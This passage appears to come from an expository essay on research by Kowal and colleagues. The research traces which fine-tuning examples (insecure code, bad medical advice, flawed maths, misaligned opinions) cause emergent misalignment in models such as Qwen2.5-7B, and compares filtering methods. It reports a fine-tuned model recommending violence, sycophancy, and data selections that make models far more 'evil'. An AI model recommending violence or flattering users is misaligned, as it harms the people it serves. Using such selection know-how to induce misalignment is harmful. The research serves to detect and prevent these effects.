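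One fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending violence, and mentioned identity checks and privacy in passing. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by topic and calculated which groups had the most influence. Standard influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest, while Concept Influence ranked historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highest. The second list is more plausible but may still not be faithful, so the retraining experiments matter more.

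Kowal and colleagues used four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and flawed solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They scored every example, retrained Qwen2.5-7B without the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones, and had another language model rate how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the ratings on every dataset, and Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on all four. The results were broadly similar for Llama 3.1 8B and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

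Training on only the 10 to 20 percent of examples with the highest scores could make a model much more evil than training on all of them. On insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report evil ratings of roughly 10 for the selected examples and 1 for the full dataset. Summing the effects of individual examples can produce this pattern. Suppose that of 100 examples, 10 contribute 1 each, 40 contribute 0.1 each, and 50 contribute -0.2 each. All 100 sum to 4, but the top ten alone sum to 10. The experiment supports the ranking and is compatible with such a sum, but it does not test whether the scores predict the size of the change.

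Kowal and colleagues also compared two faster methods. The fastest, Vector Filter, takes the dot product of v with the activations for a training example. It ignores gradients and therefore how training would change the model. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, about as long as standard influence functions. The other method, Projection Difference, subtracts the activations for the response the model would have given anyway, and took 142 seconds.

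The methods that need little compute did well when the training examples resembled the behaviour. On misaligned opinions and bad medical advice, they outperformed standard influence functions at finding the training examples that led to the evil answers. On the maths mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely. A wrong step in a calculation does not look evil, so its similarity to the concept of evil gives little indication of what training on the mistake will do. Methods that use gradients were more reliable on the maths mistakes because they estimate how each example changes the model.

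Results on real data were less clear-cut. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations, 2 to 3 percent of them toxic. Training on the full set raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its rating for evil from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score, with an evil rating of 0.8. This was the best result of any method. Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions when more than 10 percent of the data was selected. It did slightly worse with very small selections, but that difference was within the margin of error.

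Concept Influence comes closer to the mechanism standard than a score for one output does, because it identifies a quantity inside the model that the examples change. But someone has to choose the concept first, and the formula takes the concept's direction as given. It can rank insecure programs by how strongly they push the model towards "evil" without explaining why insecure programs and malicious advice share a direction.

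That connection seems to vary between models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that the harmful examples that cause the most misalignment differ from one model to another. The text alone therefore cannot explain an example's influence, which must also depend on the model, most likely on what it learned before fine-tuning.
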